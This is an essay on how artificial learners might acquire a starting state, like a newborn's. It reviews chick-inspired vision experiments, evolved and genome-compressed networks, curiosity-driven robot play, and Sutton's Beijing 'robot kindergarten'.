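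Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this problem by giving artificial networks the surroundings of a newborn. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) used results from 35 chicks that had each spent their first week with one virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks recognised the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints.

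The team rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, sent a simulated agent through it and trained networks on what the agent saw. In the first experiment, five learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% at telling the object from an unfamiliar one in new views. To read out these answers, the team had to train a simple classifier with labels, which chicks never receive. But most of the networks they later tested without labels also distinguished the two objects.

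In one comparison of convolutional networks, the network with more built-in structure scored higher before training but lower after it. These networks assume that neighbouring points in an image belong together, and each extra layer applies this assumption again. Before any training, a network with 10 layers scored 60.1% and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%. The best training method raised the smaller network's score by 28.8 points, to 88.9%, and the larger one's by only 4.2 points, to 80.3%.

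Vision transformers, which don't make this assumption about space, also learned the task. Their main built-in guidance was a rule that views close together in time should have similar representations. Like the smoothness assumption in Pierce and Kuipers's program, this rule is about signals in general and isn't specific to objects.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found that untrained transformers group objects by colour. After training on a single object in a chick's chamber, all but the smallest grouped even new objects by shape. This shift didn't occur when the team restricted where the agent could look or move. So random wandering, besides helping an agent learn about its body, supplied the varied views from which the network learned about shape. The shift from colour to shape also shows that an initial bias need not be permanent.

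### Where a small bias still pays

The table lists what each learner started with and what it acquired. The hours can't be used to rank the learners, because the tests differ in difficulty.

| Knowledge | Experience | Built in |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one object from new angles (Pandey and colleagues) | Up to 80,000 images, roughly four hours of a newborn's life | A scripted wanderer, and a bias about neighbouring points or moments |
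| Broad visual categories (Orhan and Lake) | About 200 hours from one child | A general learning rule |
| Depth, object outlines and the effects of a push (Aw and colleagues) | 132 hours from one child | A prediction task that separates motion from appearance, and procedures for questioning the network |
| Basic physics in simulated scenes (Piloto and colleagues) | 28 hours for the prediction stage | Object outlines and labels |
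| Persistence, continuity and constant shape in simple scenes (Garrido and colleagues) | 128 hours, repeated about 2,000 times | Prediction of masked parts |
| Hands and gaze (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman) | Videos of people handling things | Detectors for mover events and faces |

Recognising objects, judging depth and sorting things into broad categories therefore don't have to be built in. A learner can acquire these abilities from a few hours to a few hundred hours of varied views, which a child gets well within the first months of life. The biases that most reduce the experience needed direct the learner to the part of its input it should learn from, such as the moment a hand touches a cup or the few patches that reveal motion. These biases are easy to build in, and later learning can easily override them.

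Hidden objects are the strongest case for building in more specific knowledge. A chick can find its companion behind a screen without ever having seen anything hidden, while the V-JEPA networks trained on hundreds of hours of children's video failed most of their tests involving hidden objects. None of these networks could lift the screen and look, so a robot that can might learn faster. But a robot that works among ordinary objects will almost never be wrong to expect them to persist, so holding that belief rigidly is a smaller drawback than having to learn it by trial and error.

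## Can the starting state be evolved or taken from human data?

An engineer who writes a belief about hidden objects into a robot has to decide exactly what the robot will believe. Animals got their starting states from evolution, without a designer, and an engineer could imitate this by having a computer search for a good starting state. A quicker option is to give the robot a model already trained on human data. Either way, the designer makes fewer decisions. A search could also show whether good starting states tend to include a separate start-up process.

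### Perception, action and control

Most AI models learn almost nothing after release. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a three-part design for agents that choose their own data and keep learning, as children do.

System A learns by observing. It takes a piece of experience, predicts one part of it from another, and adjusts its parameters θ to make the average error as small as possible:

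θ* = arg min over θ of the average of L(f(x_in), x_tar)

Here x_in is the part the network f receives, x_tar is the part it has to predict, and L measures the error. V-JEPA works this way, filling in masked parts of videos.

System B learns by acting. It looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time:

J(π) = the average of Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)

In this formula, r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The reward can come from outside the agent or from its own curiosity.

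System M, for "meta-control", monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, rather than handling images or motor commands itself. It uses these signals to decide which data go where and when each system learns. During sleep, for example, it would disconnect the senses and muscles and let the other two systems learn from memory.

These parts depend on one another. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, and System B needs System A's model of the world to act efficiently. System M needs reliable error signals from Systems A and B, which in turn need System M to direct their learning. Dupoux and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg (and rooster) problem" and ask how such an agent could start learning.

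Pierce and Kuipers's robot and the Playground robot both broke the circle by acting at random at first, but this may be too inefficient in a complicated body. That is a good reason to want a better starting state, though it doesn't show that the starting state must include a separate process for the first moment.

System M isn't such a process either. Dupoux and colleagues propose that it be a built-in table of when to explore, plan and act, fixed from birth. It would determine what a newborn agent does first, but it would keep doing the same job in an adult.

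### Searching for a newborn

Dupoux and colleagues' answer to the circularity is to find all three systems together, by a search with two levels. An inner loop is one agent's life, in which it learns. An outer loop compares whole lives and changes the starting state. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of the agent's genes:

best φ = arg min over φ of L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

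The second line defines a newborn agent in terms of φ. The third is one step of learning in the environment, Env, and the agent takes K such steps. The first line is a search for the φ that gives the lowest (best) score over the agent's whole life. The next agent starts from a new φ and inherits nothing its predecessor learned.

In an invented example of such a search, a robot's life consists of 20 presses on two levers. One lever delivers food 75% of the time and the other 25%. The better lever may be on the left in one life and on the right in the next. The robot tries each lever n times, then keeps pressing whichever delivered more food, choosing at random if there is a tie. Here φ is just n.

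| Trial presses of each lever (n) | Average food in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 12.25 |
| 2 | 12.75 |
| 3 | 12.78 |
| 4 | 12.58 |
| 5 | 12.26 |

The outer loop can learn that three trial presses of each lever are best, but not which lever is better, because that changes from life to life. The result is a start-up routine, a bootstrapping algorithm in the strict sense, and nobody had to choose its length. But the search was limited to robots like those in the table, which all stop learning after their trial presses. If the levers sometimes swapped in the middle of a life, a robot that never stopped experimenting could do better, and a wider search might find one.

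The example also shows why this method takes so much computation. Two trial presses are almost as good as three, while luck changes the amount of food collected in a single life by several items. The outer loop would need more than 100,000 lives of each kind to distinguish the two reliably.

Dupoux and colleagues write that a whole life cycle is "just one data point" for the outer loop. They expect a search for φ to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points to learn from. Law's iCub experiment took 230 minutes, and a million such runs on one robot would take more than 430 years. The search therefore needs simulators that run much faster than the real world. So far, researchers have mostly used two-level searches on fairly simple problems.

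Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting the search in simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable, so that the three systems can evolve together. Some of what System M needs may be easy to find. For example, a newborn's preference for faces is just a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

They concede that this may only move the problem from the individual to evolution, and they speculate, in their own word, about how evolution solved it. The earliest animals probably managed with simple links between sensing and moving, in surroundings that demanded little learning. Some of their descendants developed better senses and limbs as their surroundings became more complex.

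Moving the problem to evolution is still progress, because a population can improve through variation and selection before any of its members perceives much. Evolution therefore avoids the circular problem a newborn faces. But engineers who use it still have to design parts of the process. Dupoux and colleagues describe the scoring function and the environments as the only parts that people would make by hand, but people also chose the three systems. Taddeo and Floridi's objection to artificial evolution applies here too, since whoever writes the scoring function decides what counts as a successful life.

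### What fits in a genome

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt from birth. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador regards evolution as an outer loop and learning as an inner one. Training an artificial network from random connections has to do the work of both, so comparing how many examples the network and a child need is misleading.

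But a genome can't list all the connections in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about a gigabyte (8 × 10⁹ bits). The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a full list would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold.

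So the genome must contain rules for wiring instead. For example, the short rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador suspects this limit is useful, because general rules are more likely than detailed ones to fit in the genome.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. One of their networks recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A smaller network, with 1,973 adjustable numbers, served as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits. The genome network received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them.

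The team alternated between the two:

1. They trained the large network briefly on digits.
2. They trained the genome network to reproduce the large network's connections.
3. They rebuilt the large network from the genome network's approximations, and started again.

After 500 rounds, the rebuilt network recognised digits well before it had any training of its own. The team describe their aim as minimising

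J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets how much a simple genome is worth. In practice they fixed the size of the genome and reduced the error.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
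| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10% right on either task. Shuffling the rebuilt connections for digits reduced performance to that level, so the genome had stored where the connections belonged and not just their typical strengths.

In another test, simulated cheetahs earned rewards for running forwards. Those that started with random connections often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, which earned about as much as running. Those that started from a genome ran normally in their first episode. When the team increased gravity by half, these cheetahs did badly at first but recovered much faster than cheetahs that started with an exact copy of a trained network.

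In the photograph task, a network started from a genome began ahead of one with random connections but, after allowing for that lead, learned at the same rate. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. The photograph genome was more general, and cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the whole trained network reduced training by the same amount.

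The formula for J helps to explain this, because it counts only untrained networks' errors. The search therefore favours networks that are already competent before training, whether or not they learn well. Dupoux and colleagues' score covers a whole life, so it would also reward fast learning. As Shuvaev's team acknowledge, their method also differs from natural evolution, because it put what each network learned back into the genome. Their results show that a small genome can hold a great deal of skill, but not how easily blind variation would find such a genome.

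Zador explains that if two species end up equally capable, the one that starts at 98% of its adult ability will outcompete the one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn. He adds that the slower species can win if learning eventually makes it more capable, or if its surroundings change too quickly for fixed behaviour to keep up. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also looks to wiring to explain innate behaviour, and gives hatchling turtles heading for the sea as an example of behaviour that evolution has encoded.

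### Evolving the drives

Researchers can also search for drives. A robot that rewards itself for certain events needs a way to determine which events deserve a reward, and a designer usually supplies it. Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007), in *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot*, used artificial evolution to find these events instead. Their simulated robot then learned its skills through reinforcement learning, with neural networks that could handle noisy, continuous sensor readings. *Evolution and Learning in an Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2007), by the same team, examines how evolution and learning interact when a robot, like an animal, has several tasks to solve.

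In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues generalize this approach. They judge a reward by the evolutionary success, across a range of environments, of the agents that learn from it. The best reward can differ from success itself. Suppose success means collecting food, and food is hidden in boxes. A robot rewarded only for food may open boxes so rarely that it never learns to, while a robot that also gets a small reward for opening boxes will find more food. Curiosity could evolve in the same way, without a designer having to think of it.

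Evolved drives can also go wrong. Dupoux and colleagues point out that evolution selected animals for reproduction, but that exploration and play often drive their daily behavior. When such drives no longer suit an animal's surroundings, they can lead to addiction or self-harm, and artificial agents with evolved drives could have similar problems.

In meta-learning, the outer loop improves the learning process itself. The number of trial presses in the lever example is a very simple case of this. Dupoux and colleagues list meta-learning, along with searches for network designs and curricula, among the methods that could solve their two-level problem. They add that nobody has yet combined these methods into an agent that learns autonomously. Shuvaev and colleagues kept the learning rule fixed, but suggest evolving it together with the wiring.

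### Borrowing a starting state from people

Engineers can avoid most of this search by starting with a pretrained model. Zador notes that an animal inherits only what fits in its genome, whereas engineers usually pass on all or most of a trained network's connections. A robot with a pretrained model can therefore start with far more specific knowledge than any newborn animal.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* whether such a robot still benefits from play. Their system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), is a group of AI agents that control a robot arm by writing short programs. The agents run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and start with ready-made functions for perceiving objects and moving the arm.

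During play, the robot has no instructions. One agent proposes tasks, and others plan them, write the programs, check each step and work out what went wrong before trying again. The system saves the useful parts of each successful program in a library of skills, and it saves a short lesson from each failed one. After 50 rounds of play, the team froze the library and gave the robot new tasks.

The system chooses which task to practise by a score:

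score = average of 1/√(N + 1) × 4r(1 − r)

N is the number of times the robot has tried a particular skill on a particular object, and the average covers all such pairs in the task. The average success rate of the skills involved is r. The first factor favours new combinations. The second is highest when the skills work half the time, and it falls to zero for skills that always work or never do. These three tasks are invented, with one object and one skill each:

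| Task | N | r | Novelty | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 8 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Open the drawer | 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hang up the towel | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The robot would practise with the drawer. If none of its skills had ever worked, every task would score zero, so this kind of curiosity needs some competence to build on. Here that competence comes from the pretrained model and the ready-made functions.

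The main result is an increase from 23.2% to 43.8% in success on 60 new tasks in a simulator called LIBERO-PRO. In a second simulator, success rose from 21% to 38%. But both comparisons set the full team of agents, with its library, against a simpler agent without one. Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of play from the effect of the team:

| Play beforehand | Simpler agent | Full team |
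|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| 50 random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| 50 tasks chosen by curiosity | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Curious play added eight or nine percentage points, while random play added only one or two. The rest of the gain came from better planning, checking and retrying. Curiosity helped the simpler agent mostly on tests of generalisation across objects. On the other four groups of tests, that agent averaged 24% after curious play, 25% after random play and 20% with no play. The full team's benefit from curiosity was spread more evenly across the tests.

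Some of the skills also transferred. In a different simulator, the simpler agent succeeded in 172 of 350 trials with the library, up from 141 without it. The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, although the robot had practised with only one arm. On a real robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 trials, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Play therefore helps even a robot that starts with a lot of human knowledge. But this robot can learn only what it can build from the functions engineers gave it, and Zhang and colleagues say these functions limit its dexterity. Stoytchev's stick-using robot had the same weakness.

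A language model can supply drives as well as skills. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system in which a person tells a robot what they want, for example to have some apples arranged by colour. The person answers questions from one language model until they are satisfied that it has interpreted the request correctly. A second model turns the request into missions, such as having an object in the hand, and a third writes a formula for each mission. The formula's value is zero when the robot has completed the mission, and higher the further the robot is from completing it. The robot then has to find out for itself how to lower this value.

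Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues did not let the language models control the robot directly, because that would bypass the gradual learning they wanted to preserve. The system produced valid missions and behaviour in tests in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot gets its understanding of what people mean from the language models and develops its skills through its own senses and movements.

### Mathematics without a sensorimotor stage

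Models trained on language now do research mathematics, including proving theorems that no person had proved. They have never shaken a rattle or searched for a hidden toy, as infants do. They shouldn't be able to do this mathematics if every mind had to build its ideas of number and logic from its own bodily actions.

It also counts against the claim that language models can't go beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment. Dupoux and colleagues list this among the criticisms of language models in their March 2026 paper and attribute it to the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check whether a model's proof is correct, and the model doesn't need a body to get that feedback. This fits Sutton's principle that a system should be able to verify what it knows.

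One reply is that these models inherit the products of human development. The people who wrote the text had all learned as infants by acting and sensing. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, people did System B's work over many generations, and the model's System A learned from the written record. The circle between perception and action doesn't arise for such a model because people have already done the acting.

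The reply is right about where the knowledge came from, so language models aren't examples of minds that grow from almost nothing, and their success is weak evidence about whether a robot could do without exploration. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the simpler agent used a powerful pretrained model, but without play it still failed more than three-quarters of its tasks in LIBERO-PRO.

But the reply doesn't show that each agent needs its own sensorimotor stage. The models learned mathematics without one, even if their teachers had gone through one. They didn't need reflexes either. Such a network typically starts with random connections, and the same rule adjusts them from the first sentence to the last. This is further evidence that learning can begin without a separate process to start it, at least when the learner doesn't have to act to get its data.

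### Sutton's robot kindergarten

Sutton wants robots to gain their knowledge from their own experience and to keep doing so for as long as they work. In September 2026, Sutton's research group Openmind and the Chinese sensor maker Tashan Technology opened a "robot kindergarten" in a former steelworks in Beijing to try this. China Economic Net's *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing* (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that for "close to 50 years" researchers had wanted robots to learn from experience.

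Kris De Asis, a researcher at Openmind, contrasts the project with the usual method, in which robots learn from human demonstrations, remote control or simulation and then stop learning. De Asis gives the example of a factory arm whose joints have worn loose. An engineer would normally repair it, but a robot that kept learning could adjust its movements to compensate.

Most of the industry instead trains robots to imitate people. The journalist 陈 (2026), in *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”*, reports that China had more than 70 robot training centres by the end of June, and that they concentrate on this approach. The Beijing kindergarten for robots has testing, learning and interaction areas. The learning area contains soft things such as plastic play balls, chosen to resemble what an infant meets first. When the surroundings give no immediate feedback, the robots can reward themselves and explore out of curiosity.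 In the interaction area, they are eventually supposed to learn by watching one another.

People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026) lists modest first goals: longer operating times, less damage and the ability to recharge without help. Only later will the team try to get robots to distinguish themselves from their surroundings, control their movements, understand objects and cooperate. De Asis considers fragile hardware the most immediate obstacle, because a robot that breaks after a few falls can't learn from them.

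For this reason, the team have built in some reflexes. When sensors detect dangerous contact or heat, they trigger responses that engineers wrote in advance. Like Serov's survival reflexes, these responses protect the robot, and nobody at the kindergarten presents them as the source of its learning.

The clearest result so far comes from a small spider-like robot. De Asis told China Economic Net that it learned to walk forwards in "maybe 40 minutes" on real hardware, with no earlier training and a reward only for moving ahead. Morti, the four-legged robot with built-in reflexes and rhythm, took about an hour. The two robots are too different for a fair comparison, but the spider robot's performance suggests that a simple body can start without built-in reflexes or rhythm.

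| Part of the starting state | Shuvaev's cheetah | Zhang's simulated robot | Spider-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Simulated cheetah | One arm | Small walking robot |
| Reflexes and ready-made movements | None | Functions for perceiving and moving | None described |
| Drives | Running forwards | Tasks that are new but not too hard | Moving forwards |
| Learning rules | Reinforcement learning | Saving programs that work and lessons from those that don't | Trial and error |
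| Timetable | None | Play first, then tests with the library frozen | None described |
| Knowledge | Connections rebuilt from a genome | A pretrained model | None |

De Asis calls the spider a very specific case, and doesn't know how long a more capable robot would take to learn general skills. Zhang (2026), in the newspaper report *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, explains that a humanoid has many more things to learn at once, including balance, energy use and temperature control. The report also describes robots at the site repeating movements and adjusting them after collisions. But according to China Economic Net, people steered the robots by remote control during the media tour, so their running and waving that day isn't evidence of learning. In October, 陈 described the project as still exploratory.

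De Asis thinks people may be too impatient with robots, since a baby takes years to master grasping. A robot could take years too, because its makers could copy what it learned to other robots. Only the first robot would then have to start from experience alone, while later ones would be given a starting state. Robots with pretrained models already begin this way, but their starting state comes from people's experience instead of other robots'.
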